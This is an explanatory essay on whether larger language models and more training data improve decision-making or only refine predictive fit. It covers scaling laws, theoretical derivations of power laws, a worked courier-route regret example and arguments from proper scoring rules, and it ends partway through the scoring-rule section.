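# Whether larger models and more training data improve decisions or only smooth representations

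## What scaling changes and what counts as a better decision

Large language models, and many other neural networks, learn by predicting. Training compares the network's prediction of what comes next in the data with what actually came next, then adjusts the network to make later predictions slightly better. Researchers have known since 2020 that these predictions improve at a steady, predictable rate as networks get bigger and data more plentiful. It is much less clear whether the same growth makes a network better at deciding what to do. A bigger model might choose better chess moves or better steps in a software project, or it might only represent more accurately what people have written about chess and software, without choosing any better.

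The sceptical argument has a simple form:

1. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a network's size and training data to its performance, measure errors of prediction.
2. A lower prediction error means a finer and less noisy fit to the patterns in the data, or smoothing for short.
3. Choosing actions that serve a goal is a different ability from fitting patterns.
4. So making a network bigger and giving it more data does not improve its choice of actions.

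The first premise is true of the best-known scaling laws, and the second is close to a definition. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because improving one ability can improve a different one, as when glasses help a short-sighted person drive better. The argument also needs the premise that better prediction does not lead to better choices, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

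Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a similar distinction in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* Their weak scaling hypothesis is only that prediction error falls as a power law of the computation used in training. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. They consider the weak hypothesis testable but uninteresting by itself, since few people would care about the curve if it had no link to what models can do. They find the strong hypothesis interesting, but they think nobody can falsify it until its defenders say in advance which abilities will appear and when.

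People who build and study these systems disagree on this question. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) expects pretraining, the long first stage of training on prediction, to keep making progress, but argues that further gains will diverge from "getting generally smarter" and that language models lack true agency. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes nearly the opposite view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which describes the many other techniques in modern AI as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor.

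### Parameters, tokens and loss

Scaling a language model means increasing its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a modern language model has billions of them. The training data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. In the example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the model is given "I really like" and scored on the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and a probability of 1% adds 4.6. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) calls the same quantity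 "average surprise" and points out that it also measures compression, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store the text with that model's help.

Loss describes the base model, the model after pretraining and before any further training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage in which companies train models to solve science problems or write code. Raschka warns that loss does not measure success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it still tracks the performance people perceive.

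### The two classic laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only the number of parameters N limited a model, or only the number of tokens D, the loss L followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

N_c and D_c are constants that depend on the tokenization. The important values are the exponents, which are tiny. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and doubling the data multiplies it by about 0.94. The network's width and depth hardly affected the loss when the total number of parameters stayed the same.

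Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E stands for the unpredictability of text itself, the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

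For ten times the computation, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same computation as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks, which is one reason to consider model size and data together when assessing the effects of scale.

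*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the constants on different web text and got an optimal model of 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, compared with 40 billion from the published constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula forecasts loss poorly for runs much larger than those used to fit it, and that the errors grow with the difference in size. The 2022 constants are therefore better for showing the shape of the curve than for forecasting the loss of a particular frontier model.

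### How little the loss falls

At Chinchilla's size of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.083, a data penalty of 0.163 and a loss of 1.937. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about a hundred times the computation. The penalties would drop to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss would fall by about 6%, to 1.814. The geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14.4% to 16.3%. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5%.

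*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, emphasizes this rate of return. On the 2020 curve, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the computation. If one defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, the computation needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow this fast. Ord concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but adds that real-world effects may scale much better than the metric does.

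A small change in loss need not mean a small change in anything else. In the worked example, most of the loss is the floor of 1.69, which no model can remove. The part that scaling can remove halved, from 0.247 to 0.124. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that distance from such a floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a significant gain in quality. Gopher and Chinchilla give this some support. By the 2022 formula their losses differ by less than 3%, yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7% on MMLU, a test made of exam questions from many subjects. Exam answers are not decisions in any rich sense, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on the tasks people care about. Still, Ord's figures show that scaling takes a lot of resources, which doesn't mean that it only smooths representations.

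Loss also falls slowly in frontier models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models, all measured on the same held-out code. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that. Scaling is only one possible cause, since OpenAI could also have changed its data and training methods.

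### Putting a number on a decision

Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as how well an agent achieves its goals across many kinds of environments. This is roughly the ability that the third premise distinguishes from prediction. Testing whether scale improves it requires a way to score choices.

A hypothetical courier crosses a city every morning by one of two routes. The back road always takes 35 minutes. The motorway averages 24 minutes on dry mornings and 40 on wet ones, when it often jams. Half the mornings are wet.

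A policy is a rule that maps what the courier has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Motorway if dry, back road if wet" is a policy. The reward for each trip here is minus the minutes it took, and a policy's return is its total reward. Regret is the gap between that return and the return of the best available policy. The courier's best policy averages 29.5 minutes. Taking the motorway every day averages 32, so its regret is 2.5 minutes a morning.

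Suppose the courier's firm has logs of past trips. On dry mornings its drivers always took the motorway. On wet mornings they still took it seven times in ten, out of habit. Behaviour cloning means training a model to predict these recorded actions and then using it to choose, and it is the closest equivalent in decision-making to next-token prediction. A small model that misses the effect of the weather will predict "motorway" with 85% probability every day, for a loss of 0.42. A larger one learns the drivers' habits exactly and reduces the loss to 0.31, the lowest possible on these logs.

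Whether the larger model makes better decisions depends on how its predictions are used to choose actions. The logs also record how long each trip took, so a model can learn to predict trip times as well as choices.

| How the firm turns predictions into a route | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest recorded choice | 32.0 min (regret 2.5) | 32.0 min (regret 2.5) |
| Pick at random, using the predicted probabilities | 32.45 min (regret 2.95) | 31.25 min (regret 1.75) |
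| Predict both travel times and take the shorter | 32.0 min (regret 2.5) | 29.5 min (regret 0) |

In the top row, the large model can predict that the back road is faster in the rain but still takes the motorway. Researchers call this failure to act on knowledge that a model can state correctly a knowing-doing gap. Goal-directedness, a related term, is how fully a system uses its abilities towards a given goal, as distinct from how capable it is.

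Other methods can cut regret without scaling. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the rewards its own actions bring, so a model that tried the back road on enough wet mornings would learn to choose it. Inference compute is computation done while the model is in use, such as simulating both routes before the courier sets off. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It might supply the courier with live traffic reports.

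These additions can be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and credits most of OpenAI's progress in between to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open models' scores on a general capability index kept rising at about half the usual pace even with base-model loss held constant.

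### Three readings of the argument

The strongest version of the conclusion, that scale never improves decisions, would be refuted by one clean case in which a larger model gets a higher return with everything else equal. The middle row of the courier's table shows that such a case is at least coherent. The top row shows how scale could fail to improve decisions, where the loss falls by more than a quarter and no choice changes.

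A more careful sceptic would say that scale improves decisions only up to the level shown in the data. The large clone in the middle row matches the drivers' average of 31.25 minutes and then stops improving, because it has nothing left to learn from their choices. But if one driver in the logs always checked the weather and chose correctly, a model that could tell the drivers apart might imitate that driver and have no regret. The level shown in the data would then be that of the best driver, which limits the model much less than the average does.

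On the mildest reading, scale improves decisions only when combined with something else, such as training on outcomes, search over possible actions or an explicit rule for choosing among predicted results. In the bottom row, picking the shorter predicted time leaves the small model no better off than in the top row, but it removes all of the large model's regret. Neither the extra size nor the new rule helps without the other, so it makes little sense to credit scale with a share of the 2.5 minutes.

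The recent history of language models fits this last reading fairly well. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes dramatic improvements in reasoning and in the pursuit of objectives to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models. Raschka similarly argues that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. Pachocki could accept most of this and still attribute the intelligence to the predictor. An experiment can separate these positions only if it changes a model's size or data while keeping its reinforcement learning, inference compute and harness the same. Last year's product and this year's usually differ in all of these.

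## The case that scale only refines a picture of the data

If larger networks lower their loss only by fitting the same patterns more finely, it should be possible to derive a scaling law from that process alone. Physicists and mathematicians have found several such derivations. Together they make the best theoretical case for the sceptical view, and they also show its limits fairly clearly.

### Cutting a surface into smaller regions

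*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the fact that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. If million-pixel photographs of a face differ only in the angle of the head and the brightness of the lamp, two numbers identify each photograph, and all the photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface inside a million-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and the number of independent directions along it is its intrinsic dimension, d.

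Suppose a network has to learn a function whose value changes gradually along this surface. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. The network divides the surface into regions of width s and uses its parameters to describe the function inside each one. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 holds s^(-d) such regions. Ignoring constants, N parameters therefore allow regions of width s = N^(-1/d).
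2. If the network assigned one constant value to each region, its error there would be proportional to s. Networks built from the common units called ReLUs can fit a straight slope in each region instead. Only the function's curvature then causes error, and that error is proportional to s².
3. The loss grows with the square of the error. This is true by definition for squared-error loss, and it also holds for the part of the cross-entropy loss that lies above the floor, as long as the errors are small. The loss is therefore proportional to s⁴.
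4. Substituting for s gives a loss proportional to N^(-4/d).

With d = 20 the exponent is 0.2, so ten times as many parameters reduce the loss to 10^(-0.2), or about 63%, of its previous value. Halving the loss takes 32 times as many parameters. Halving the width of every region takes 2^20 times as many, about a million, and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. On a two-dimensional surface, ten times as many parameters would cut the loss to 1% of its previous value. A high dimension thus explains both why the loss falls so slowly with scale and why it keeps falling over so many orders of magnitude.

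This is smoothing in its purest form. The larger network does exactly what the smaller one did, in smaller regions.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training "student" networks of many sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured the dimension of the data from the students' internal activations and found that it was close to 4 divided by the scaling exponent. Results from a set of small image classifiers also fit the formula well.

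Language models didn't fit the formula 4/d for the scaling exponent, where d is the dimension of the data. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2. Their theory permits this because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and a function with some simple structure can be easier to learn. At 90 dimensions, the formula would leave 90% of the loss after a tenfold increase in parameters, whereas the measured exponent leaves 84%. Measurements of such high dimensions are unreliable, so little can be concluded from the gap, but the theory's best results still come from toy problems and images.

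One of the toy problems shows what "simple structure" can mean. Sharma and Kaplan added together the outputs of two teachers with three inputs each. The data then had about six dimensions, but the students' loss fell at the rate expected for three. One would expect this if the students had learned to split the problem into its two independent parts and model each separately, which would be more than cutting a surface into finer pieces.

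The derivation also assumes a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the data change whenever the policy changes, and Sharma and Kaplan wrote that it was less clear how to apply their theory there.

### Power laws without learned features

A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input, such as whether an image has a vertical edge at a certain point. Networks normally learn which features to compute during training. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) analyzes a model whose features are instead random and fixed, so training only finds the best weighted sum of them.

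The data in the model vary along many independent directions, and the amount of variation falls as a power law from one direction to the next. If the kth direction carries variation proportional to k^(-1.2), the total variation beyond the first N directions is proportional to N^(-0.2). Adding random features lets the model capture more of these directions. With N features and plentiful examples, its loss is therefore proportional to N^(-0.2), so ten times as many features reduce the loss to 63% of its previous value, as on the 20-dimensional surface. The loss stops falling when training examples run short, and adding examples to a model with too few features leads to a similar plateau. The model reproduces the main behaviour of real scaling curves without learning any representation.

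A scaling law depends on how the right answers relate to the inputs as well as on the data's covariance spectrum, the list of how much the data vary along each direction. Maloney and colleagues found this when they compared synthetic data with images of handwritten digits, both with 784 input numbers. After a large layer of random features, both had power-law spectra extending well beyond 784 directions. On the synthetic data, however, the loss stopped improving at about 784 training examples, while on the digits it kept falling. Their explanation is that the digits' pixels still held the information that determined the right answers, while the synthetic inputs had lost some of it.

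A scaling law doesn't need a power law in the data either. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections. At each step the walker moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. The model only has to learn a table of which nodes connect to which, and neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still followed a power law in both parameters and data. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced several classic scaling results for language with two-layer transformers that saw only 100 tokens at a time.

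The random walks undermine the covariance explanation, but they still support the sceptic's case, because a textbook scaling law appeared in a task with no goal and no reward for any choice.

Real networks do learn their features, and theorists disagree on how much difference this makes. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) found that networks that learned features had substantially different exponents from its random-feature model, and *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) derived new exponents that describe such networks more accurately. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) argues that the tail of the covariance spectrum still sets the exponent when features change during training. If learning features only changes the exponent, an observer cannot tell whether a network has learned features just by seeing a power law.

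### Why a smooth fit needs a large network

A curve can pass through every data point and still swing wildly in between. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that avoiding such swings takes many more parameters than hitting the points. Fitting n points takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is now the number of dimensions of the input. For a model f with p parameters, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms:

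Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

The Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), is the maximum rate at which the model's output changes as its input changes. The label noise has variance σ², and ε is how far the model's squared error on its training data falls below σ². Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lowest possible value of Lip(f).

The proof relies on the fact that, in high-dimensional space, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs if they are spread out in certain common ways. A function of steepness L therefore has only about an exp(-nd/L²) chance of matching n noisy labels. A family of models with p parameters effectively contains about exp(p) different functions, so none is likely to fit the labels unless p is at least about nd/L². *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants and the same rate.

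In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared the bound with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Assuming an effective dimension of 15 to 150, they predicted that a smooth model would need one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy on slightly altered images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained to resist such alterations had at most about a billion at the time.

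The theorem gives the sceptic a reason, unrelated to intelligence, why networks need to be big. It shows that small models which fit noisy data must be jagged, but it doesn't show that large models are smooth or that smoothness is all they gain. It also applies only to models that fit their training data more closely than the noise should allow. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted puts its loss above the noise floor, so the theorem doesn't directly constrain it.

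Smoothness can also improve decisions. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better*, a network without it may recognise a giraffe and then label a barely altered picture of it a gerbil. A courier's policy with the same defect might switch roads because a rain gauge reading rose by a hundredth of a millimetre, and a smoother policy would have less regret. Bubeck told the magazine that robustness "seems like a prerequisite to generalization", although according to the article nobody knows how necessary it is for other abilities.

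### What a power law does not imply

The surface and random-feature derivations support a narrower and more careful argument than the sceptic's. According to this argument, scaling laws follow from the covariance of the data, which records only how pairs of quantities vary together. If a large model is trained on any data with the same covariance spectrum as language, its loss will fall at the predicted rate, whether or not the data have any deeper structure. The model will become an excellent predictor of those data without doing anything that people would recognise as intelligent. So a power law doesn't imply that a model has learned useful representations. Whatever explains a language model's abilities must come from structure that covariance misses, such as the way sentences and ideas are built out of parts.

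The conclusion is only about what one can infer from a loss curve. The argument starts from the premise that neural networks are useful because they learn good representations, and the question is what makes them do so. Someone could accept every step and still expect a larger model to make better decisions, for reasons that don't show up in the curve.

Its premise about covariance is too strong, though. Besides the handwritten digits and the random walks, language provides direct evidence against it. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast loss falls with more data, using no adjustable parameters, and their predictions closely matched models trained on two collections of text. They needed two statistics. The first is how quickly the correlation between pairs of tokens fades with distance, which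 is the kind of thing covariance measures. The second is how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model sees more of the preceding text, which can depend on relations among many tokens at once.

The conclusion survives this, because it needs only one case in which a power law appears without useful representations, and random features provide it.

### Databases and pixels

One comparison likens a network's parameters to the pixels of an image. More pixels leave room for larger or more detailed structures, but a 100-megapixel camera with a bad lens still takes bad pictures. The comparison helps explain why parameter count alone predicts so little about quality. But it is weak as an argument that scale cannot improve decisions, because parameters, unlike pixels, act on each other's results and can together form a procedure.

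In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, describes deep learning models as curves fitted to large datasets, and a language model as an "interpolative database". In his view, training stores millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt works like an address that retrieves one of them or a blend of several. For example, a request to explain list sorting in the voice of a pirate retrieves facts about sorting and a program for changing style. Chollet argues that scaling up stores more programs and packs them more densely, which raises scores because most benchmarks are in effect memory tests.

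Chollet argues that deep networks adapt poorly to new situations. He distinguishes local generalization, which is handling inputs close to the training data, from extreme generalization, which is handling situations unlike anything seen before with little or no new data. In one of his examples, which involves choosing actions, a deep network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to find the settings that land a rocket on the moon, while engineers can work out the physics and succeed within a few. He writes that he began pointing out such weaknesses in 2017, and that models four or five orders of magnitude larger still have them.

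Several of his examples are out of date. He says language models are helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data, but frontier systems now solve mathematical problems that no human had solved. This refutes his claims about what deep learning can do, but not his claim that scale isn't enough, because those systems combine a large base model with reinforcement learning and a lot of inference compute.

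In Chollet's account, a model is a database that holds programs as well as facts, and one of those programs could be "compare the expected travel times and take the shorter route". A model that becomes large enough to store and retrieve that program has gained a new way of selecting actions. His account therefore fits the careful sceptic's view, that scale improves decisions up to the level shown in the data, better than the view that scale never improves them.

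The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI scaling myths", published in 2024 on their site AI as Normal Technology, that scaling laws describe only perplexity, which is computed directly from the loss and is more or less irrelevant to users. Users care about new abilities, and no law governs when those appear. If models can learn only the tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once it covers all the tasks. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

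This was a forecast about future scaling, and they granted that increases in scale had brought new abilities up to then. It's a reason to distrust extrapolation, but it isn't evidence that the gains already made were only smoothing.

### Scale as a growing list of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the same smooth curve from learning that happens in discrete steps. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. Each one is a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill that a network either has or doesn't have. Some quanta help with prediction far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

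Suppose the kth most useful skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^(-(α+1)), and each skill cuts the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an excess loss proportional to n^(-α), due to the skills it still lacks. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters, N, and the excess loss falls as N^(-α). With α = 0.2, a network with ten times the parameters has 63% of the excess loss.

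Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to demonstrate the process. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to say whether a particular set of three bits, hidden among 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. Average loss fell smoothly as networks and datasets grew. But on each subtask, networks failed below roughly a certain size and succeeded above it, so the smooth curve was an average over hundreds of jumps.

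If language works like this, the sceptic is wrong that scale only refines a picture of the data. A larger model can have skills that a smaller one lacks entirely, and some of those skills may be ways of making decisions.

The evidence from language is mixed. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss of the Pythia models, an open family in several sizes, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They also grouped tokens by how similarly the smallest model processed them, hoping that each group would correspond to a skill. Many groups looked like they did, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about -1.24, against a predicted -1.08, and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2.

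They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and granted that a smooth process might explain language models more simply. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the skills model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. But *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes later work that split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs the average had hidden. The skills model shows that a smooth curve can hide jumps, but how much of language modelling consists of such jumps remains open.

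### Less interference and more averaging

Evidence from inside real language models is more favourable to the sceptical view. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, as directions in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. These directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition.

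Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how superposition affects loss in a toy model. When they suppressed superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss depended on how many it left out, much as in the skills model. When they encouraged superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between feature directions is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions (the network's width), so doubling the width halves this part of the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

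"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" found strong superposition in four families of open language models, with loss inversely proportional to model width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. This is consistent with small models already having every feature in a noisy form and larger ones reducing the noise. The result counts against the claim that the data's spectrum fixes the exponent, because here the geometry of the representation does. It doesn't rebut the view that scale only smooths representations, since reducing interference between existing features is almost a definition of smoothing.

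However, the toy model has no transformer layers, and the comparison with real models treats individual tokens as the features. The work therefore covers how models store features but little of how they process them. Liu, Liu and Gore also warn that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in reasoning or in how well reinforcement learning works on them.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) examines what extra layers do in a transformer. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the model's internal state. Extra layers might build more abstract ideas out of simpler ones, or they might each make a similar estimate with different errors, so that adding layers averages the errors out.

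The evidence better fits the idea that layers act like a committee, averaging their estimates. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers made similar, small adjustments for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each adjustment was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and successive adjustments were largely unrelated. Based on about 200 results from the Chinchilla experiments, the part of the loss due to limited depth was estimated to fall as depth to the power -1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the -1 that averaging would give. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) proposes that the committee-like behaviour comes from the nonlinear way transformers combine information from different tokens.

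This is the best evidence for smoothing in actual language models, but the first and last layers made large changes whatever the model's depth, and the researchers conclude that no single account explains everything. The measurements are also averages over ordinary text. If only one token in ten thousand requires a plan or a difficult choice, a mechanism for handling it could appear with scale and hardly affect the average, so researchers who look for planning inside models search for specific mechanisms.

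### One curve from several mechanisms

Three quite different processes give the same curve in the examples worked above.

| Account | What extra parameters add | What gives an exponent of 0.2 | Reducible loss left after ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | Smaller regions of a surface | Data with 20 dimensions | 63% |
| Maloney and colleagues | More random features | Variation along the kth direction proportional to k^(-1.2) | 63% |
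| Michaud and colleagues | More skills | Use of the kth skill proportional to k^(-1.2) | 63% |

It is impossible to tell from the loss alone which process produced it. Sceptics can fairly say that smoothing is enough to produce a scaling law, but it doesn't follow that smoothing is all that happened in a given network. Defenders of scale also infer too much from the loss if they treat its steady curve as proof of growing intelligence.

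A network may smooth its picture of the data and learn useful structure at the same time. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Predicting these sequences as well as possible requires working out the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. As training continued on fresh data, the loss fell roughly as a power law, and so did the error in reading these probabilities off the network's activations. As the network fitted its data more finely, its activations came to represent the hidden states more accurately, although it never observed them. That kind of information could help with decisions, for example when a courier needs to know whether the motorway is jammed.

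The experiment used small networks of about 142,000 parameters each, and Farrugia-Roberts increased the training but not the size. In one much longer run, the error in the beliefs eventually rose again and began to level off. He claims only a correlation between better representations and better predictions. Still, "only a finer picture" would be a misleading description of what a network gained in this case.

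Among models trained on the same mix of data, loss may also be a better guide to ability than sceptics think. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that such models had similar abilities across a wide variety of tasks when their loss was equal, even if they differed in size, architecture and amount of training data. The relation between loss and ability varied from task to task, and lower loss did not always mean better performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that two models can have the same average loss but different patterns of errors, which could reflect different abilities.

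## The case that better prediction makes better decisions

Defenders of scale reply that a good enough predictor has to model whatever produced its data. People wrote nearly all the text that language models first learned from, much of it to argue, plan, bargain or explain what they had done. On this view, a network can predict such text well only if it captures something of how people think and choose.

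The best-known statement of this view is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the data.

Gwern describes how this might happen as the loss falls. A network that guesses at random needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5 bits, learning words cuts it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and after that each further drop in the loss is tiny. For example, a network that gives "he" and "she" equal odds after a woman's name wastes one bit. That is only 0.014 bits per character in a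 73-character sentence, but any reader would notice the mistake.

People need only about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between models and people consists of the hardest cases, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, whether a character is still alive ten sentences later, or what a dozen scheming dinner guests want from each other.

The same may be true of decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs. People differ mainly in rare choices, where one mistake among millions of decisions can land someone in prison. A small improvement in the average decision could be very valuable if it came in those choices. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses scaling because the loss falls slowly.

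The essay also suggests why a network would learn general procedures instead of memorizing examples. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a procedure for addition would take. But it can't store every sum on the internet, so with enough data the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them.

Gwern at first doubted this argument, writing that it had always felt "too much like a magic trick". Perfect prediction might require understanding, but Gwern worried that the necessary text might not exist, or that networks might use their capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. Pachocki holds a similar view today, and Kaplan reports that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Neither point shows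 how much of that strength lies in choosing actions.

### Modelling the people behind the text

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer the approximate beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and that these inferences affect what the models write.

Andreas's first example is an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels showing which type of author wrote each one, and trained a small network to predict them. About a third of the articles the network produced fitted each type of author. A linear readout of the network's activations halfway through an article could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas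 started the network in the average state for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

A 2017 experiment that Andreas describes found something similar with real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, and one of its 4,096 neurons tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. On film reviews, the neuron's activation predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, although the network had not been trained on any ratings. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by holding the neuron at a high or low value.

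Andreas describes a language model in terms a sceptic might use, as "just a smoothed version" of the distribution of human writing. But when people with aims produced the data, a network can fit it better by keeping track of those aims, so smoothing the data and modelling decision-makers can be the same process.

The encyclopedia network's articles contradicted one another, though, so the network itself was not an agent with beliefs. A network that models how an author would choose does not necessarily make good choices itself.

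### The value of a better forecast

There is also a mathematical argument, based on proper scoring rules, that a lower loss means better decisions. A scoring rule grades forecasts, and it is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Squared error and cross-entropy loss are both proper.

Every regular proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted total of regret over many decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Shuford and colleagues (1966) and Savage (1971), and credits Schervish (1989) with recognizing that the decisions differ in how much a person gives up by acting. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the result to writing a function as a sum of simple waves.

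Suppose a shipper can pay c to protect a parcel worth 1 from rain. The true chance of rain is 0.3, but the forecast is 0.6, and the shipper pays whenever the forecast exceeds c.

- If c is below 0.3, the shipper pays, which is the right choice.
- If c is above 0.6, the shipper doesn't pay, which is also right.
- If c is between 0.3 and 0.6, the shipper pays c to avoid an expected loss of only 0.3. The regret is c − 0.3.

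If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average regret is the area of a triangle with a base and height of 0.3:

∫ (c − 0.3) dc from 0.3 to 0.6 = 0.3² / 2 = 0.045

This is half the squared error of the forecast. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles the costs at the start, so its total is the full squared error.

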